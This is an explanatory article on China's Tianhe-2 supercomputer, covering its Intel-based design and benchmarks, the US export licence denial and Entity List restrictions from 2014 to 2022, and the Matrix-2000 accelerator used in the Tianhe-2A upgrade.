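# Tianhe-2: the supercomputer, the US export ban and the Matrix-2000 replacement

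## How Tianhe-2 was built and how fast it was, 2013–2014

Tianhe-2, or Milky Way-2, is a supercomputer that China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) built for the National Supercomputing Center in Guangzhou (NSCC-GZ). It ranked first in the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest computers, from June 2013 until June 2016. Most of its speed came from chips made by the American company Intel. The US government later refused Intel a licence to supply the successors to those chips, and NUDT instead fitted an accelerator of its own design, the Matrix-2000.

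A supercomputer of this type consists of thousands of computers, called nodes, that work together on one problem. Each node has its own processors and memory, and a fast network carries data between nodes. Many designs add accelerators (also known as coprocessors), chips that sit beside the main processor and do bulk arithmetic. An accelerator does more arithmetic per watt than a main processor because more of its silicon is arithmetic units and less is circuitry for running one complicated stream of instructions quickly, but the program must be regular enough to keep those units busy.

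Speed is measured in floating-point operations per second, which are additions and multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. A petaflop (PF) is 10^15 of these operations per second, here always with 64-bit numbers. The TOP500 ranks machines by a single test, Linpack, which times the solution of a very large system of linear equations. The ranking lists both the measured speed and the peak speed. No machine reaches its peak, which would require every arithmetic unit to be busy on every tick of the clock.

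### The builder, the host and the bill

NUDT is a military university in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province, and answers to both the Ministry of Education and the Ministry of National Defense. It built China's first supercomputer, Yinhe-1, in 1983, and its Tianhe-1A ranked first on the TOP500 list in November 2010. NUDT first assembled and tested Tianhe-2 in Changsha. The machine's permanent home was the Guangzhou centre on the East Campus of Sun Yat-sen University, according to the university's *Tianhe-2 becomes the world's fastest supercomputer and will enter SYSU East Campus* (2013).

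Inspur, a large Chinese server maker, manufactured Tianhe-2. Wu (2015), an Inspur engineer, credits the company as co-developer in *Tianhe-2, the world's fastest supercomputer*, but Intel's *Milky Way-2 Wins #1 Supercomputer in the World According to Top500.Org* credits NUDT with the design and dates Inspur's delivery of the first nodes to early April 2013. About eight weeks later, NUDT had run the benchmark on the full system. This was two years ahead of the expected deployment, and the machine's first place on the June list came as a surprise.

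The 863 Program (the science ministry's fund for high technology), the province of Guangdong and the city of Guangzhou paid for Tianhe-2. It reportedly cost 2.4 billion yuan, about $390 million, compared with a reported $100 million for Titan, the American machine it displaced. Both figures come from press reports cited in *The Tianhe-2 Supercomputer* (Tsay, 2013), an analysis for the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation. Tsay also cites an estimate that the 863 Program had set aside 1.2 billion yuan for supercomputing, plus 600 million for software, for all of 2011–2015. If these numbers are right, the province and the city paid a large part of the cost. Specialists at the San Diego Supercomputer Center told Tsay that reaching Tianhe-2's speed was largely a matter of money, and that American firms could have matched it with the same budget.

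### Inside a node

Tianhe-2 had 16,000 nodes. Each node had two 12-core Intel Xeon E5-2692 processors and three 57-core Intel Xeon Phi 31S1P accelerators. A core is a unit that runs its own stream of instructions. Each node had 195 cores, for a total of 3,120,000.

A chip's peak speed is its number of cores, times the operations each core can finish per clock cycle, times the clock frequency. A Xeon core could work on four 64-bit numbers at once and finish four additions and four multiplications per cycle, for a total of 8 operations. A Phi core worked on eight numbers at once and could finish 16 operations per cycle, but its clock ran at half the speed of the Xeon's.

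- One Xeon: 12 × 8 × 2.2 GHz = 211.2 gigaflops
- One Phi: 57 × 16 × 1.1 GHz = 1,003.2 gigaflops, or about 1.003 teraflops
- One node: 2 × 211.2 + 3 × 1,003.2 = 3,432 gigaflops, or 3.43 teraflops
- The machine: 16,000 × 3.432 teraflops = 54.9 petaflops

Rounding the Phi to 1.003 teraflops before doing the same sum gives the official peak of 54,902.4 teraflops in TOP500's *June 2013* (2013).

The Phis supplied 3,009.6 of each node's 3,432 gigaflops, or 88%. With the Xeons alone, Tianhe-2 would have had a peak of 6.8 petaflops, a quarter of Titan's, so access to Intel's accelerators mattered a great deal. NUDT planned to reach a peak of 100 petaflops by 2015, according to *High Performance Interconnect Network for Tianhe System* (Liao, Pang and colleagues, 2015). It could not get near that figure without a new accelerator.

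Tianhe-2 had 125 computing cabinets, each holding 128 nodes with a total of 256 Xeons and 384 Phis. Another 45 cabinets held the network, storage and service equipment. The whole installation covered 720 square metres.

### How a program used the Phi

The Phi connected to the node through PCI Express, the standard link for add-in cards. It had about 8 gigabytes of its own memory, while the node's two Xeons shared 64 gigabytes. *Scalability-Centric System Design for Large Scale Computing*, a set of slides by NUDT's Yutong Lu, lists several ways a program could use the Phi. In "native" mode, the whole program ran on the Phi. In "symmetric" mode, Xeons and Phis ran copies of the program that exchanged messages.

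The third way, "offload", kept the main program on the Xeon. When the program reached a heavy loop that the programmer had marked, the Xeon copied the loop's input data across the link into the Phi's memory, started the loop on the Phi's cores, and copied the results back at the end. While the Phi ran the loop, the Xeon could do a share of the work or sit idle.

The first difficulty was the link to the Phi, which carried at most 8 gigabytes a second in each direction, or one billion 64-bit numbers. The Phi could do a trillion operations in the same time, so a loop had to perform about a thousand operations on every number it received, or the Phi would spend most of its time waiting. Programmers avoided this by leaving data on the card between loops and by copying the next batch while the Phi worked on the current one. Both techniques required carefully rewriting old code.

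Even with the data in place, the loop had to split into some 200 threads to fill the Phi's cores, and each thread had to handle numbers in groups of eight. Lu reports a speed-up of about 4.5 times on Tianhe-2 from this grouping alone, so a program that neglected it left most of the chip's capacity unused. The work also had to be divided between the Xeons and the Phis. For an aerodynamics code called HCFD, NUDT's programmers found the best balance at 0.6 to 0.8 units of work on the Phi side for each unit on the Xeon side, although on paper a single Phi was 2.4 times as fast as both Xeons together. The gap between those ratios is a fair measure of how far a real program fell short of the peak figure.

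Intel marketed the design as an improvement on its predecessor. Tianhe-1A had used Nvidia graphics chips, which need their own programming language, whereas programmers could use the same languages and tools for Xeon and Phi. That made it easier to get a program running on the Phi but did not make it fast, as Intel conceded. "Offload acceleration today is a burden for programmers," Intel executive Raj Hazra told journalists in 2013 (IT Pro, *Intel tops high-performance computing list with Xeon Phi*). Hazra was introducing the next Phi, Knights Landing, which could serve as a node's main processor and so eliminate the link. NUDT wrote a programming model to spread work over all the chips in a node. Existing tools typically sent work to only one accelerator (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2014, *OpenMC*), and a Tianhe-2 node had three.

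### The Chinese parts

Tianhe-2's network, operating system, front-end processors and most of its software were Chinese. "They are only using Intel for the main compute part," Jack Dongarra said in June 2013, according to IEEE Spectrum. Dongarra, a University of Tennessee computer scientist who introduced Linpack and helps compile the TOP500, had visited NUDT that May.

The network, TH Express-2, was the most original of these. NUDT designed both of its chips: one that connects a node to the network and one that routes traffic. The routing chip had 16 ports, and each port moved 80 gigabits a second in each direction. In practice a program could send 6.3 gigabytes a second from one node to another, with a delay of about two microseconds. (NUDT's 2015 paper gives 24 ports and faster lines, but those figures match the successor network, TH Express-2+.)

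NUDT laid the network out as a fat tree. In an ordinary tree, all traffic between distant branches shares a few links at the top. A fat tree adds links towards the top, ideally with as many going up from each switch as come in from below, so that two halves of the machine can exchange data at full speed. Liao and colleagues chose it because no other practical layout offered more bandwidth between halves, and because it limited the number of expensive optical cables between cabinets. Groups of 32 nodes shared a switch board inside the cabinet, and 13 large switches with 576 ports each connected the groups.

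Even so, the network was slow compared with the processors. A node could perform more than 4,000 operations in the time it took to receive one number from a neighbour. This was bound to slow down programs that communicate a lot between nodes.

Users reached the machine through a front end with 4,096 FT-1500 processors, NUDT's own 16-core chip. At 144 gigaflops each, these had a combined peak of about 0.6 petaflops, roughly 1% of the machine's official peak, which excludes them. Tsay recalls that Chinese reports in 2010 had suggested the entire system would use domestic processors. Tsay saw their use in only the front end as a sign that Chinese chips were not yet powerful enough for a machine of this rank.

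The nodes ran Kylin, NUDT's version of Linux. Storage was a harder problem because large simulations save their state at intervals, with thousands of nodes writing at once. The shared disks held 12.4 petabytes but took in only about 100 gigabytes a second, so saving the machine's entire 1.4 petabytes of memory would have taken nearly four hours. NUDT added a faster layer in front of the disks, with 256 input-output nodes that could absorb bursts of more than a terabyte a second. *Hybrid hierarchy storage system in MilkyWay-2 supercomputer* (2014) describes its file system, H2FS, which presents local and shared disks to programs as one set of folders. In Lu's tests, three scientific codes wrote data 2.8 to 5 times as fast with H2FS.

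Dongarra and Tsay agree on the facts. Tianhe-2's components were largely Chinese, but Intel processors did the arithmetic that the ranking measures.

### What the benchmarks measured

On Linpack, Tianhe-2 reached 33.86 petaflops, or 62% of its peak. Titan, at the US Department of Energy's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reached 17.59.

Linpack suits accelerators unusually well because it performs so many operations on each number that the slow links hardly matter. Solving n equations takes about (2/3)n³ operations on a table of n² coefficients, so the work per coefficient grows with the size of the problem. An early five-hour run, which Dongarra reported after the visit to NUDT, used 14,336 nodes and 50 gigabytes of memory on each. That much memory holds a table with about 9.5 million rows, and the solution takes some 5.7 × 10^20 operations, or more than six million per coefficient.

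Tianhe-2 still fell 38% short of its peak speed on Linpack. According to Lu's slides, a single node with its three Phis reached about 76.5% of its peak, and the full system reached 61.6%. More than half of the shortfall therefore arose inside the node, between Xeon and Phi, and the rest came from scaling up to the full system. The K computer in Japan, which had no accelerators, reached 93%.

Many scientific programs are quite different. A weather or engineering model divides space into cells that interact only with their neighbours, so nearly all the coefficients in its equations are zero. HPCG, a newer benchmark, times the solution of a system of equations of this kind. RIKEN's *K computer shines in new HPCG benchmark* (2014) explains that the benchmark requires a balance between calculation, memory and communication. In the central step, the computer fetches each coefficient from memory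 for one multiplication and one addition, and the arithmetic units then wait for the next coefficient. The table shows the first results, published in June 2014 (HPCG, 2014), alongside the TOP500 figures.

| Machine | Peak (PF) | Linpack (PF) | HPCG (PF) | HPCG as share of peak | Power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-2 | 54.9 | 33.86 | 0.580 | 1.1% | 17.8 |
| K computer | 11.3 | 10.51 | 0.427 | 3.8% | 12.7 |
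| Titan | 27.1 | 17.59 | 0.322 | 1.2% | 8.2 |

Tianhe-2 also ranked first on HPCG, but it was only about a third faster than the K computer, compared with more than three times as fast on Linpack. Later in 2014, researchers raised its HPCG result to 0.623 petaflops by dividing the work better between the Xeons and Phis. Its HPCG result was a low percentage of its peak speed, but Titan's was hardly better. HPCG doesn't represent every program, and Lu puts ordinary applications at somewhere below 5 to 10% of peak, well above HPCG and far below Linpack.

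A third test, Graph500, involves almost no arithmetic. It measures how quickly a machine can follow the links in a huge network of points, such as a social network. Graph500 lists Tianhe-2 in sixth place with 2,061 billion links per second, against 23,751 billion for the leader, Sequoia, an IBM machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The comparison is harsh on Tianhe-2 because NUDT ran the test on 8,192 nodes, about half the machine. The listing gives 24 cores per node, which means that only the Xeons took part, but a Phi's wide arithmetic units are of little use in this kind of search.

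Tianhe-2 drew 17.8 megawatts while running Linpack, and Wu gives 24 megawatts with cooling included. The cooling used chilled water from a city system. Tianhe-2 achieved 1.9 gigaflops per watt, which was good for its day, and Intel praised it as one of the most power-efficient systems on the list. Titan and Sequoia, the machines ranked directly below it, were both more efficient, at more than 2.1 gigaflops per watt.

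### Six times first

Tianhe-2 led the TOP500 in June and November of 2013, 2014 and 2015, each time with the same 33.86 petaflops and each time ahead of Titan. The sixth win, in TOP500's *November 2015* (2015), came at a quiet time for the whole field. Six of the ten fastest machines then dated from 2011 or 2012. (TOP500's tables now label the 2013 machine "Tianhe-2A", a name that properly belongs to the later upgrade.)

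Another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight at the supercomputing centre in Wuxi, ended Tianhe-2's run in first place in TOP500's *June 2016* (2016), with 93 petaflops on Linpack. It was nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2 and drew 15.4 megawatts, and all its processors were designed and made in China. It did relatively worse on HPCG, reaching 0.3% of its peak according to TOP500. The National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology built TaihuLight. NUDT, which built Tianhe-2, had planned its own 100-petaflop system for 2015, but that system had still not appeared on the list.

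## The US licence denial and the Entity List, from 2014

NUDT was relying on Intel to reach its target of 100 petaflops. Feldman reported in *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops* (2017) that it planned to replace Tianhe-2's Xeon Phis with their successor, Knights Landing. The Xeons would supply 6.8 petaflops, so each of the 48,000 accelerators would have had to supply about 1.94 teraflops, slightly less than twice as much as the old Phi.

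TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China* (2015), an extract from an earlier story on the website VR World, reports instead that NUDT planned to double the size of the machine, to 110 petaflops, with the same Intel chips. That is almost exactly twice 54.9, but a machine of twice the size would have drawn about 36 megawatts on Linpack, which makes Feldman's version, also dependent on Intel, more likely.

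The upgrade would have been worth up to $1 billion to Intel, according to insideHPC's *Feds Restrict Intel Processors in China* (2015). That looks high, because the entire first machine reportedly cost $390 million, and VR World reported that Intel had sold its chips for it at a discount of nearly 70%.

### The refused licence

In August 2014 the US Department of Commerce told Intel that it needed an export licence to ship Xeon and Xeon Phi parts for certain supercomputer projects of its customer Inspur. Intel applied, and the department refused. This account comes from Intel's statement in The Register's *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins*, which gives no date for the refusal.

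Intel stopped its shipments at once but disagreed with the decision. "We don't believe the license was necessary," its spokesman Chuck Mulloy said in Xinhua's *Experts blast U.S. for blocking supercomputer tech exports to China* (2015). He pointed out that the products were off-the-shelf and sold worldwide.

US export rules control some goods because of what they are and others because of how the buyer will use them, so even an off-the-shelf chip can need a licence. If officials see an unacceptable risk of a forbidden use, they can tell a company that a particular sale needs a licence, even if the company could sell the same chip to another Chinese customer without one. The August notice appears to be an example, although Intel did not give the notice's legal basis.

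### The rule of February 2015

The department took a separate and broader step on 18 February 2015. Its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, added NUDT and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin to the Entity List (*Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List*, 2015). Foreign organisations on the list can receive goods covered by US export rules only with a licence.

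Hardly anyone noticed until VR World reported it in April. Press reports then tended to treat the two actions as one. MyJoyOnline's *Intel hit by supercomputer chip ban*, for example, attributes the refusal of Intel's application to the online notice, but the February rule mentions neither Intel nor its application. CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects* pointed out that the bureau had not listed Inspur, the customer in the 2014 case.

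The decision was made by the End-User Review Committee, which represents the departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury. The committee adds a name to the list by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote, so a single department can keep an organisation on the list indefinitely.

The committee can list an organisation without proof if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the organisation has taken part in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or that there is a significant risk it will. Its stated reason for listing the four Chinese bodies was that NUDT had used American processors, coprocessors and boards to build Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". In the export rules this phrase covers research and design work on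 nuclear weapons as well as explosions, so the committee was not accusing China of using the machines in nuclear tests, although some newspapers assumed it was.

The licence requirement covered all items under US export rules, including products that normally need no licence for China. It applied whenever one of the four was the buyer, an intermediary, the recipient or the end user, so a sale through Inspur for use in Guangzhou needed a licence. The usual exceptions did not apply.

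The bureau set a policy of case-by-case review for applications to supply the four Chinese bodies, so "ban" describes the effect of the US measures better than the text of the rule. It set a presumption of denial for seven other parties listed that day, in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates, for supporting the Haqqani Network, a militant group. Clark (2015) reported in *U.S. Agencies Block Technology Exports for Supercomputer in China* that licences for the Chinese sites were "usually subject to a policy of denial", but that phrase comes from the rule's general description of the Entity List. Two lawyers quoted by Welitzkin (2015) in *Blocking of chip exports could backfire* read the rule correctly and expected rigorous review, with some denials. The department had already refused the one application that mattered for the upgrade.

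### How strong is the nuclear claim?

The US government published no evidence for the allegation. The Register asked the committee for its reasons and got no reply. In the February rule, the bureau explained that decisions to remove names from the list draw partly on classified information, which it cannot release. Decisions to add names presumably do too. The bureau has since repeated the allegation twice, in 2019 and 2022, again without evidence.

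The claim is still plausible. China's last declared nuclear test was in 1996, and a country that does not test its weapons needs another way to judge whether a changed design will work or an old warhead still works. The United States has also stopped testing, and Tsay explains that its laboratories instead use supercomputer models to evaluate the explosives in a weapon and predict how ageing affects its parts.

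Such models need very large machines, and a designer can use almost any amount of extra speed. The program divides the device into small cells and calculates the state of each cell over many short time steps. Halving the width of the cells in three dimensions requires eight times as many cells and usually time steps half as long, so the work grows about sixteenfold.

The public evidence that Tianhe-2 did such work is circumstantial. Tsay notes that NUDT is a key base for research on advanced weapons. One of the eight priority areas for supercomputing software in 2011–2015 under the 863 Program, which helped pay for the machine, was the simulation of fission and fusion. But fission and fusion are also how existing and future power reactors work, and the other areas included drug research and animation. The obvious user for weapons simulations would be the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics,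 which designs and tests China's nuclear weapons and has been on the Entity List since 1997, according to the Federal Register's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020). The 2015 rule does not mention the academy, or any particular project or user.

The Chinese side said little in response in 2015. The Guangzhou centre declined to comment, and one of its employees told CIO that staff were "not very clear on this situation". NUDT, the other two centres and the industry ministry did not respond to Clark, who instead cited earlier remarks by Tianhe-2's designers that the machine was mostly for scientific projects such as genome research.

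A fuller rebuttal came in 2021, after the United States had added more centres to the Entity List. Zhang Yunquan, a former director of the supercomputing centre in Jinan, told China's state broadcaster that military projects cannot run in civilian centres because secrets might leak (Yu and Li, 2021, *China has always prepared for a tech decoupling*). In the same interview, Zhang called developing nuclear weapons the most important function of supercomputers, citing the American arsenal as the example.

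Zhang's argument is somewhat persuasive, because weapons designers would prefer a machine of their own to one they share with university researchers. It is weaker for Tianhe-2 than for most machines, because a military university built Tianhe-2 and ran it in Changsha before it went to Guangzhou. The allegation remains unproven on the public record, but the committee's legal test did not require proof.

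### The argument of 2015

The officials who made the decision gave little public justification for it. The reasoning given in the rule was that American parts had gone into machines believed to serve nuclear weapons work, and that reviewing each export in advance would let the government block further shipments. Horst Simon, deputy director of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, told Welitzkin that the Commerce Department has to balance business against security and was unlikely to have acted without serious security concerns. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo made the case more fully in 2021, arguing in ITPro's *US limits exports to Chinese supercomputing entities* that supercomputing is vital to the development of perhaps almost all modern weapons, so American technology should not support it in China.

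Simon nevertheless expected the policy to backfire by giving China more reason to develop its own chips and leading foreign customers to see American suppliers as unreliable. Jack Dongarra also told Xinhua that the ban would "probably accelerate the development of a processor designed in China". Intel had the most to lose. Burt (2015) reported in *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers* that Intel was earning $10 billion a year in China, and that the listing also shut out Nvidia, whose graphics chips were in Tianhe-1A.

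The Register was harsher and called the decision "blowback", the CIA's term for the unintended harm that an action does to its own side. It cited Michael Hayden, a former head of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. Hayden recalled that when he took over the NSA, he argued against the US restrictions then in force on exporting computers above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. The agency still wanted faster computers than its targets had, but the limits were damaging the American computer industry, which the agency depended on for its own success.

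Hayden's point applies only partly to Tianhe-2. The old limits restricted sales to whole countries, and Hayden still favoured them for Cuba and North Korea. The 2015 rule named four organisations and left Intel free to sell to the rest of China. Intel lost one large customer, so the damage to the wider industry depended on whether other buyers were scared off, as Simon feared.

Critics also doubted that the controls would work. The Register thought a shell company could easily buy Xeons on the open market and ship them to China. This conflicts with the prediction about Chinese chips, because NUDT would have had little need to design its own if it could easily have bought Intel's accelerators through a middleman. A middleman might have obtained a few hundred processors, but the upgrade called for tens of thousands of a new and specialised product, and Intel would probably have noticed an order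 of that size. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Government Restricting Supercomputer Chip Exports To China* added that China already had nuclear weapons, which made the stated reason sound strange. That objection is weak, since a country with an arsenal still has designs to improve and old warheads to check.

The prediction that the ban would speed up Chinese chip development was harder to dismiss, and The Next Platform's *China Intercepts U.S. Restrictions with Homegrown Supercomputer Chips* describes it as the general expectation at the time. However, China was already funding such chips, as Simon acknowledged, so the ban could bring them forward or add money but did not start the effort. In the short run, NUDT had no supplier for its machine's upgrade.

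### Tighter rules, 2019–2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security had issued the 2015 rule without advance notice, partly because it feared that the organisations would otherwise set up aliases. Its *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) reported that NUDT had since bought items under another name, Hunan Guofang Keji University, at four addresses not on the list. The alias resembled the university's own name, since "guofang keji" is Chinese for "national defence technology". The bureau added the name and the addresses to NUDT's entry. More importantly, the rule moved NUDT from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial, a change that appears in the table at the end of the rule but not in the explanatory text.

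The 2019 rule also widened the allegation to "nuclear explosive simulation and military simulation activities" and added five other Chinese organisations to the Entity List, including the supercomputer maker Sugon. According to the bureau, Sugon, NUDT and an institute in Wuxi were leading China's work on exascale machines, which are at least ten times as fast as the one NUDT had planned for 2015.

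In April 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security added seven more Chinese supercomputing organisations to the Entity List, all with a presumption of denial. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) covers the supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou and three chip designers. One of the designers was Phytium, also known as Feiteng, the name of NUDT's own line of processors. The stated grounds were less specific than in 2015. The bureau said the seven supported China's military, its "destabilizing" modernisation "and/or" its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but did not specify which of them did what. China's foreign ministry replied that the United States merely wanted to keep its technology monopoly, according to CGTN's *MOFA spokesperson* (2021).

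These listings covered American goods, but many supercomputer parts that rely on American technology are made in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued that October, extended the controls to such parts for 28 listed organisations, including NUDT, Phytium and the centres in Guangzhou, Changsha and Tianjin. A foreign-made product now needs a US licence if it is the direct product of certain American software or technology, or of a plant built on them, and the supplier knows that it is for one of the 28. This matters a great deal to a chip designer that depends on a foreign factory. Zhang had warned in 2021 that Phytium could lose its manufacturing altogether.

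The same rule restricts supplies for any supercomputer in China, whoever owns it. The bureau defined a supercomputer as a system with a peak of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet, the volume of about 400 large racks. The original Tianhe-2 would have been well below that threshold, but the upgrade Intel could not supply would have roughly met it.

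The October 2022 rule also replaced case-by-case review with a presumption of denial for the three centres listed in 2015, the policy that NUDT had faced since 2019. NUDT's entry had by then grown to three aliases and eight addresses.

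## The Matrix-2000 chip and the Tianhe-2A upgrade, 2015–2018

NUDT replaced the Intel accelerators it could not buy with its own chip, the Matrix-2000. Yutong Lu presented the chip at a supercomputing conference in Frankfurt in July 2015, five months after the Entity List rule. NUDT installed it in Guangzhou in 2017. The fullest public description is a report by Jack Dongarra, who attended a forum in Guangzhou that September. HPCwire (2017) quotes much of the report.

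### From one core to 128

The Matrix-2000 has simple cores that execute instructions strictly in program order. A more complex core can work on later instructions while an earlier one waits for data. Simple cores therefore stall more often, but they take up less silicon, so more fit on a chip.

Most of a core's speed comes from its two vector units, which apply one instruction to several numbers at once. Each unit is 256 bits wide, so it holds four 64-bit numbers, and it can do a multiplication and an addition on each of them per cycle. A core can therefore do 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 operations per cycle, the same as a core of the old Phi.

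*MOCL* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2018), an NUDT paper on the chip's software, describes how the cores are arranged. Four cores form a cluster and share a cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. Eight clusters, arranged in a four-by-two grid called a mesh, form a "supernode" of 32 cores. Each cluster has a router that passes messages to its neighbours. The chip has four supernodes, each linked directly to the other three.

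Within a supernode, the hardware keeps the caches consistent, so a core never works with an outdated copy of a number that another core has changed. This protection does not fully extend from one supernode to another, according to The Next Platform's *China Arms Upgraded Tianhe-2A Hybrid Supercomputer* (2017). To a programmer, the chip is therefore rather like four 32-core processors in one package. Its peak speed at 1.2 GHz is:

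- One core: 16 × 1.2 GHz = 19.2 gigaflops
- One supernode: 32 × 19.2 = 614.4 gigaflops
- One chip: 4 × 614.4 = 2,457.6 gigaflops, or 2.458 teraflops

The Matrix-2000 draws up to 240 watts and has nearly two and a half times the peak speed of the Phi it replaced.

### Fast arithmetic, slow memory

The chip's weak point is the supply of data to its cores. The chip has eight channels of DDR4-2400, the ordinary server memory of the time. Each channel moves 8 bytes 2.4 billion times a second, so the eight together carry at most 153.6 gigabytes a second. To run at full speed, the cores must do 16 operations for every byte they fetch, or 128 for every 64-bit number.

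That is the best case, because memory never quite reaches its theoretical rate. Intel's Knights Landing also had some DDR4-2400, which reached about 90 gigabytes a second in a standard test, against a theoretical limit of 115, according to Dongarra's September 2016 slides, *International HPC Activities*. If the Matrix-2000 does equally well, it gets about 120 gigabytes a second and needs about 20 operations per byte.

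The table compares the Matrix-2000 with two generations of Intel chips and the processor in Sunway TaihuLight, using Dongarra's figures for the other chips. The Knights Corner model in the table, the 7120P, was somewhat faster than the one in Tianhe-2.

| Chip | Peak (teraflops) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Operations per byte at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights Corner (7120P) | 1.21 | 181 (measured) | 6.7 |
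| Knights Landing (fastest model) | 3.46 | about 490 (measured) | 7.1 |
| Matrix-2000 | 2.46 | 153.6 (theoretical) | 16 |
| SW26010 (TaihuLight) | 3.06 | 136.5 (theoretical) | 22.4 |

Intel nearly tripled both arithmetic performance and memory bandwidth from one generation to the next. NUDT doubled arithmetic performance, but its chip's theoretical memory bandwidth is lower than the measured bandwidth of Intel's 7120P.

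Dongarra judged in 2017 that the Matrix-2000 offered "about the same level of performance" as Knights Landing, and called this an impressive result for such a short time. WikiChip's *Matrix-2000* describes it as "not nearly as powerful". Dongarra is roughly right about peak speed. The Matrix-2000 has 71% of the peak of the fastest Knights Landing, and about 92% of the 2.66 teraflops of a slower 64-core model that several laboratories bought. Its memory bandwidth is less than a third of what Knights Landing achieved.

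Knights Landing had only 16 gigabytes of fast memory. A program with more data than that had to use slower DDR4 memory as well, where the Matrix-2000 was probably ahead, with 64 gigabytes per chip and more channels.

The slow memory limits some programs more than others. HPCG does only two operations on each 8-byte coefficient, so a memory bandwidth of 153.6 gigabytes a second would limit a Matrix-2000 to about 38 gigaflops, or 1.6% of its peak. By contrast, a program that simulates boson sampling, an experiment in quantum optics, needed only about 0.3 gigabytes a second on Tianhe-2, according to *A Benchmark Test of Boson Sampling on Tianhe-2 Supercomputer* (2016). The researchers expected the program to suit the Matrix-2000 well.

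### The chip that NUDT showed in 2015

In *Overview of Tianhe2 System and Application*, Lu promised that the 2015 design would have 32 to 64 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips with a very wide connection to the processor. NUDT delivered the promised capacity but not the bandwidth. The Next Platform suspected that high-bandwidth memory was too difficult and expensive to make. The chip reached its planned speed of about 2.4 teraflops, but it needed 240 watts instead of about 200.

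Lu called the chip a "GPDSP", presumably a general-purpose digital signal processor. Signal processors handle steady streams of data, such as radar echoes or sound. They typically do a few kinds of arithmetic very efficiently, but much of the work must be organised by the programmer or the compiler, the program that translates source code into the chip's instructions. Feldman described the Matrix-2000 as a signal processor adapted for general computing.

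The design presented in 2015 fits that description. The Next Platform reported at the time that each core would have its own vector memory and use very long instruction words, a technique in which the compiler packs several operations into a single instruction. The 2017 chip has conventional cores with caches, and Zhang and colleagues report that it has no separate on-chip memory for programs to manage. It is an ordinary many-core processor, much closer to a Xeon Phi than to a signal processor.

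The Next Platform questioned in 2017 whether NUDT had used the "GPDSP" label to mislead outsiders, and reported a rumour that the cores were based on designs from the British company ARM. A change of plan seems more likely. *Tianhe-3 and the exascale road in China*, a later set of NUDT slides by Wang, gives both the label and high-bandwidth memory to the Matrix-2000's planned successor, so NUDT may have postponed the signal processor and put a simpler chip into Tianhe-2 under the same name.

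### New software for a new chip

Intel had supplied the compilers and other tools for the Phi, but NUDT had to write its own for the Matrix-2000. Each accelerator runs a small version of Linux, which starts threads on the cores and exchanges data with the Xeons over PCI Express. On top of Linux, NUDT supported two standard ways of writing programs, including OpenMP, in which the programmer marks the loops that the accelerator should run, much as on the Phi.

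The other standard, OpenCL, lets the same program run on chips from different makers. The programmer writes a short function, called a kernel, that handles one data item, and the system runs it for every item. Items belong to work-groups, whose members can share data and wait for one another. Graphics chips run the members of a group side by side on many small arithmetic units. A supernode has only 32 cores, so it would lose a lot of time switching among thousands of tiny tasks if it ran them this way.

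Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote MOCL, a version of OpenCL that assigns each work-group to a single thread. For a group of 256 items, MOCL's compiler wraps the kernel in a loop from item 0 to item 255, which one thread runs while the other 31 threads of the supernode handle other groups. If the kernel contains a barrier, where every item must wait for all the others in its group, the compiler splits the kernel at that point and makes a loop from each part, so that the first part finishes for all items before the second begins.

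Zhang and colleagues tested MOCL on 70 standard programs. With 32 threads, these ran on average 7.1 times as fast as with a single thread on the same chip, against an ideal of 32. A program with 4,096 work-groups reached 31.7. Others had only one or two work-groups, which left most of the cores idle. A few ran more slowly with 32 threads than with one, because their kernels took only about 100 microseconds and managing the threads took longer than that. The tests show how well MOCL spreads work over the cores, but they give little indication of how fast the chip is, since they include no Xeon Phi or graphics chip for comparison.

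OpenCL programs written for graphics chips could run on the Matrix-2000, but often ran poorly. On a graphics chip, copying data into a small on-chip memory first can speed up a program. The Matrix-2000 has no such memory, so the copy goes into the same slow DDR4 as the original data and only adds work. Removing this step from four programs made them 1.3 times as fast on average. The order in which a program reads its data mattered even more. A matrix multiplication ran 17.7 times as fast when each work-item read neighbouring addresses as when it read scattered ones.

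MOCL also treats each supernode as a separate device, so a node has eight devices and the program has to divide its work among them. A fluid-dynamics program with a fixed amount of work ran hardly any faster on more than eight devices than on eight, although Zhang and colleagues describe its scaling as good. It scaled better when the problem size grew with the number of devices.

### The upgraded machine

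Each node of Tianhe-2A keeps its two Xeons but has two Matrix-2000s in place of the three Phis. The peak performance of a node is 2 × 211.2 + 2 × 2,457.6 = 5,338 gigaflops, and the 17,792 nodes have a combined peak of 94.97 petaflops. NUDT had built the boards in two halves, so it could keep the half with the Xeons and replace the other.

The table compares Tianhe-2A with the original Tianhe-2 and the upgrade planned in Lu's 2015 slides. Its figures for Tianhe-2A come from HPCwire, Wang and the June 2018 TOP500 list (TOP500, 2018).

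| | Tianhe-2 | Plan of 2015 | Tianhe-2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 16,000 | about 18,000 | 17,792 |
| Peak (PF) | 54.9 | about 100 | 94.97 (2017), 100.68 (2018) |
| Linpack (PF) | 33.86 | not given | 61.44 |
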